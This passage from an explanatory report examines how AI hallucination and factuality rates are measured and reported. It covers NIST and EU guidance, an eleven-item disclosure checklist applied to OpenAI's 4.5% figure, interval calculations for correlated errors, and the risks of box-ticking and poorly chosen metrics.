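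*x* = *Lf* + *e*,

where *x* is the list of a model's test scores, *f* is its level of each underlying ability, *L* records how strongly each score depends on each ability, and *e* is error specific to each test. If the tests in the table are valid, SimpleQA and the memory test should both depend heavily on one ability, and the document test mainly on another.

The main obstacle is that larger models do better at almost everything, so the analysis may find one general factor that mostly reflects size. Kearns used scores from 4,395 models on 19 tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. In the simplest version, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns then added model size and an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, and the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. The S-shape seems to account for most of this change, since a version without model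 size gave nearly the same split.

The new model also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than an existing method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant. The data included no factuality scores, so these results don't validate any published hallucination rate. A publisher could already take the simpler step of reporting how its test correlates with two or three others.

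### Guidance, laws and purchasing rules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated testing, in January 2026. Adoption is voluntary, and comments closed on March 31, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers how evaluators should analyze results statistically, share test details and qualify their claims.

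Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports these practices but argues that average accuracy can hide how a system fails. Suppose two chatbots each give wrong answers 10% of the time. One always fails on the same tenth of questions, while the other has a 10% chance of failing on any question. Asking again would expose none of the first chatbot's errors but about 90% of the second's, because the second chatbot's next answer would usually be different. The researchers therefore want evaluators to run each test several times and report the variation for each task. They also found, across 14 models, that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

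In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, published further guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing an automatic checker with human judgments on a representative sample, recording the model version, provider and settings, and keeping the final test questions separate from those used to adjust prompts. This guidance is voluntary too, and it still cites NIST's draft.

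Another NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), is closer to a standard form for public documents such as system cards. Its basic template for a model has eight fields, and only the one that identifies the model is required. Evaluation is optional, so a document can conform without giving any error rate. But anyone may write a "profile" that makes a field compulsory for a particular purpose and adds more detailed ones. A hospital association, for instance, could write a profile that requires a factuality score with its denominator and interval. NIST plans to submit the final version for consideration as an international standard, which would also be voluntary.

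Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires only high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers must declare that level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't name a metric or require an uncertainty interval. A tool that helps judges research the law can count as high-risk, while a similar tool for a law firm generally doesn't. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because people ask it factual questions.

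Most of the act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as courts and hiring, and until August 2, 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU also has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility, as the International Network points out. But signing the code is voluntary, and the chapter is about large-scale risks from the most advanced models, so it doesn't cover an ordinary error rate in an advertisement.

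A July 2025 US executive order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-26-04, tells agencies to write these requirements into contracts and to request documents such as model cards. Companies that want federal contracts must therefore offer models that meet the requirements, but neither document sets a maximum error rate or a method for measuring errors.

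The CHART guideline, which several medical journals published in 2025, is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Researchers who follow it identify the exact model, report their prompts and when they ran them, and explain how they defined and graded a good answer. Journals can require authors to follow it, but it doesn't apply to a company's advertising.

Reuel and colleagues' evaluation cards combine existing records about a model and a test into one page. The cards show which information is missing and, by design, give no grades or pass marks. They include a plain-language version for non-specialists.

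The table shows what would happen under each of these if a publisher stated only "hallucination rate: 4.5%".

| Instrument | Would the bare figure be enough? | Whom does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | No, it needs uncertainty, test details and qualifications | Nobody |
| International Network guidance | No, it also needs a human check of the checker | Nobody |
| NIST documentation template (draft) | Yes, and so would no figure at all | Nobody |
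| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Possibly, if the provider explains the metric | Providers of high-risk systems, once the rules apply |
| US purchasing rules | They set no metric or threshold | Agencies, and vendors through contracts |
| CHART | No, it needs the model version, prompts and grading method | Researchers, if a journal requires it |
| Evaluation cards | Yes, but readers would see the gaps | Nobody |

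The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies is more specific about advertised figures than EU or US federal rules, but it binds only one company.

### A disclosure list

A reader who acts on a factuality score needs most of the information in the next table. Items marked "Synthesis" draw on problems in the earlier cases and do not appear in this form in any of the named proposals. The other items come from those proposals, with some adaptation to factuality.

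| Item | What to state | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The property measured and what counts as an error | Bean and colleagues |
| Intended use | Which decisions the score can support | Amironesei and Dunietz |
| Question source | How many questions, and how the publisher chose them | Bean and colleagues |
| Settings and tools | Reasoning level, web access and instructions | International Network |
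| Denominator | What the rate is a share of, with the counts | Synthesis |
| Abstentions | How often the model declined, and how this affected the score | Synthesis |
| Checker | Its identity, detection rate and false-alarm rate against human labels | International Network for the human check, Lee and colleagues for the two rates |
| Human agreement | How often people working independently gave the same label | Synthesis |
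| Interval | The range of plausible values, allowing for related errors | Bean and colleagues |
| Date and version | When the test ran, and the versions of the model, questions and checker | International Network |
| Known failures | Topics and types of error on which the model or the checker does badly | Bean and colleagues |

The list is short enough to fit on one page of a system card. The importance of each item depends on the test. For example, a measure of human agreement is necessary for a test of medical advice but hardly necessary for one with one-word reference answers.

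### The list applied to OpenAI's 4.5%

OpenAI's rate for gpt-5-thinking came from an automatic checker's verdicts on answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. It is one of the better-documented figures of its kind, but OpenAI's system card fully covers only one of the eleven items.

| Item | Status | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Partly disclosed | Counts minor and major factual errors, but doesn't define "minor" |
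| Intended use | Missing | No statement of which decisions the rate can support |
| Question source | Partly disclosed | Prompts representative of ChatGPT use, without their number, dates, topics or languages |
| Settings and tools | Partly disclosed | Web browsing on, but no reasoning level |
| Denominator | Disclosed | All factual claims in the answers |
| Abstentions | Missing | No rate of declining |
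| Checker | Partly disclosed | A language model with web access that agreed with people on 75% of claims, but no name or separate error rates |
| Human agreement | Missing | No figure for how often people agreed with each other |
| Interval | Missing | No stated interval or sample size |
| Date and version | Partly disclosed | Publication date and model name, but no test date or checker version |
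| Known failures | Missing | No breakdown of the 4.5% by topic or type of error |

How much each missing item matters depends on what the reader is using the score for. Someone comparing gpt-5-thinking with o3 can probably manage without most of them, because o3's rate was nearly three times as high under the same test. Someone deciding whether to check an answer about a tax deadline needs the absolute rate, which depends on the checker's two error rates, and would also want a rate for tax questions. OpenAI's December 2025 update partly met this last need for GPT-5.2 by reporting on finance and tax as a separate area.

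Knowing how often people agree with each other would help a reader interpret the 75%. If two people also agreed on only 75% of claims, the checker would agree with a person about as often as another person does. If they agreed on 95%, the checker would look much worse, unless people tended to miss the same errors.

The interval is easy to get wrong because claims in the same answer are related. If *r* is the error rate, *n* the number of claims and *m* the average number of claims per answer, an approximate 95% margin either way is

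1.96 × √( *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* × (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ) ).

ρ ranges from 0, if errors are independent, to 1, if each answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Suppose OpenAI had tested 1,000 answers with 7.5 claims each. The margin of error on the 4.5% figure would be 0.5 percentage points if errors were independent, 0.8 if ρ were 0.3, and 1.3 if ρ were 1. A publisher that treated all 7,500 claims as independent could make its result look more than twice as precise as it is. NIST's report AI 800-3 describes more detailed statistical methods and demonstrates them on results from 22 models.

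A fuller disclosure need not be long. This one uses invented numbers for everything except the 4.5%:

> We sampled 1,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations at random from June 2025. With web search on and default reasoning, gpt-5-thinking made 7,500 factual claims, and our checker flagged 4.5% of them. The model declined to answer in 30 conversations. In a separate test on real claims that people had labeled, the checker caught 80 of 100 errors and wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 correct claims. After correcting for the checker's errors, we estimate that 4.4% of claims were wrong (95% interval 3.1% to 5.8%). Two reviewers agreed on 90% of labels. Errors were most common in answers about local law. We do not recommend using this rate for medical decisions or for answers without web search.

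In this example, the corrected rate is almost the same as the raw rate because the checker's misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. If the checker had wrongly flagged 30 of the 1,000 correct claims instead of 10, the corrected rate would be about 1.9%. Readers of OpenAI's actual disclosure can't distinguish between these two situations.

### Cost and confidentiality

Publishers already know most of what is on the list. OpenAI must know how many answers it tested and what reasoning level it used, so it could state these with almost no effort. Human labeling takes more work. At five minutes per claim, labeling 1,000 claims takes about 83 hours, which is a small expense for a company with a billion users but a large one for a charity.

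The International Network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited budgets and leaves open which practices they should prioritize. A small evaluator could reasonably check fewer claims and report a wider interval, or state that nobody has compared the checker's verdicts with human ones. Either would be more useful than an exact-looking percentage alone.

Filling in forms is also a burden, and Reuel and colleagues note that developers have often failed to adopt such documentation. Their software reduces the work by collecting information that publishers have already released, but it can't recover a sample size that a company never published.

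Publishers have good reasons to keep test questions secret. If the questions are released, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores will be too high. Questions taken from ChatGPT conversations can also contain private information. But the disclosures recommended here don't require publishing all the questions. A company can describe how it chose them, state how many there were for each topic, and release a few examples.

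Outside evaluators can run checks on data that isn't public. NIST has a voluntary program that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. OpenAI could give an auditor a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with personal details removed. The auditor could have people label the claims, then publish the checker's detection and false-alarm rates without releasing the conversations.

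The Texas settlement lets the company have an auditor confirm its score instead of disclosing how it defines an error. An auditor who depends on the company for future work may be reluctant to report a bad result. A published audit should therefore include the definition, the counts and who paid for the audit, and the company should not be able to block its publication.

### Box-ticking and bad metrics

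A publisher can complete every item on a disclosure form and still tell readers very little. The statement "we validated our checker against human reviewers" could describe GPT-4-turbo on the interview summaries, where it missed most of the errors. Claims of validity can be equally uninformative. Bean and colleagues counted 53% of papers as presenting evidence that their test measured the right thing, but in some of those papers the evidence was only a suggestion that the test's design better captured what users want.

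Asking for numbers instead of assurances makes empty answers easier to spot, because a reader can see that a detection rate of 41% is poor or that the figure is missing. Numbers can still mislead if the publisher measures them on easy claims, so the human labels need to come from a representative sample, and an outside evaluator should occasionally repeat the measurement. This would probably do more good than adding ten more items to the list.

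The more serious danger is that a standard makes a poor metric compulsory. If regulators had adopted AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate in the autumn of 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, which probably declined nearly every question, would have officially ranked first. Developers would have had a reason to make their models less useful. The International Network describes a related problem, that automating a test can push evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily score.

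Article 15 of the AI Act avoids this by leaving the metric open, but a provider may then pick the one that makes its product look best. NIST's profiles could have the same weakness if each industry wrote a profile around its preferred metric. Regular revision would help, although a company that has trained its models for the old metric has an interest in keeping it.

A standard can avoid much of this problem by requiring counts instead of a particular score. For short questions, a report would give the numbers of right, partly right, wrong and declined answers. For long ones, it would give the numbers of correct, wrong and undecided claims, plus the number of answers with at least one serious error. Readers can use the short-question counts to calculate accuracy, the net score or AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, or to apply a penalty for wrong answers that suits their decision.
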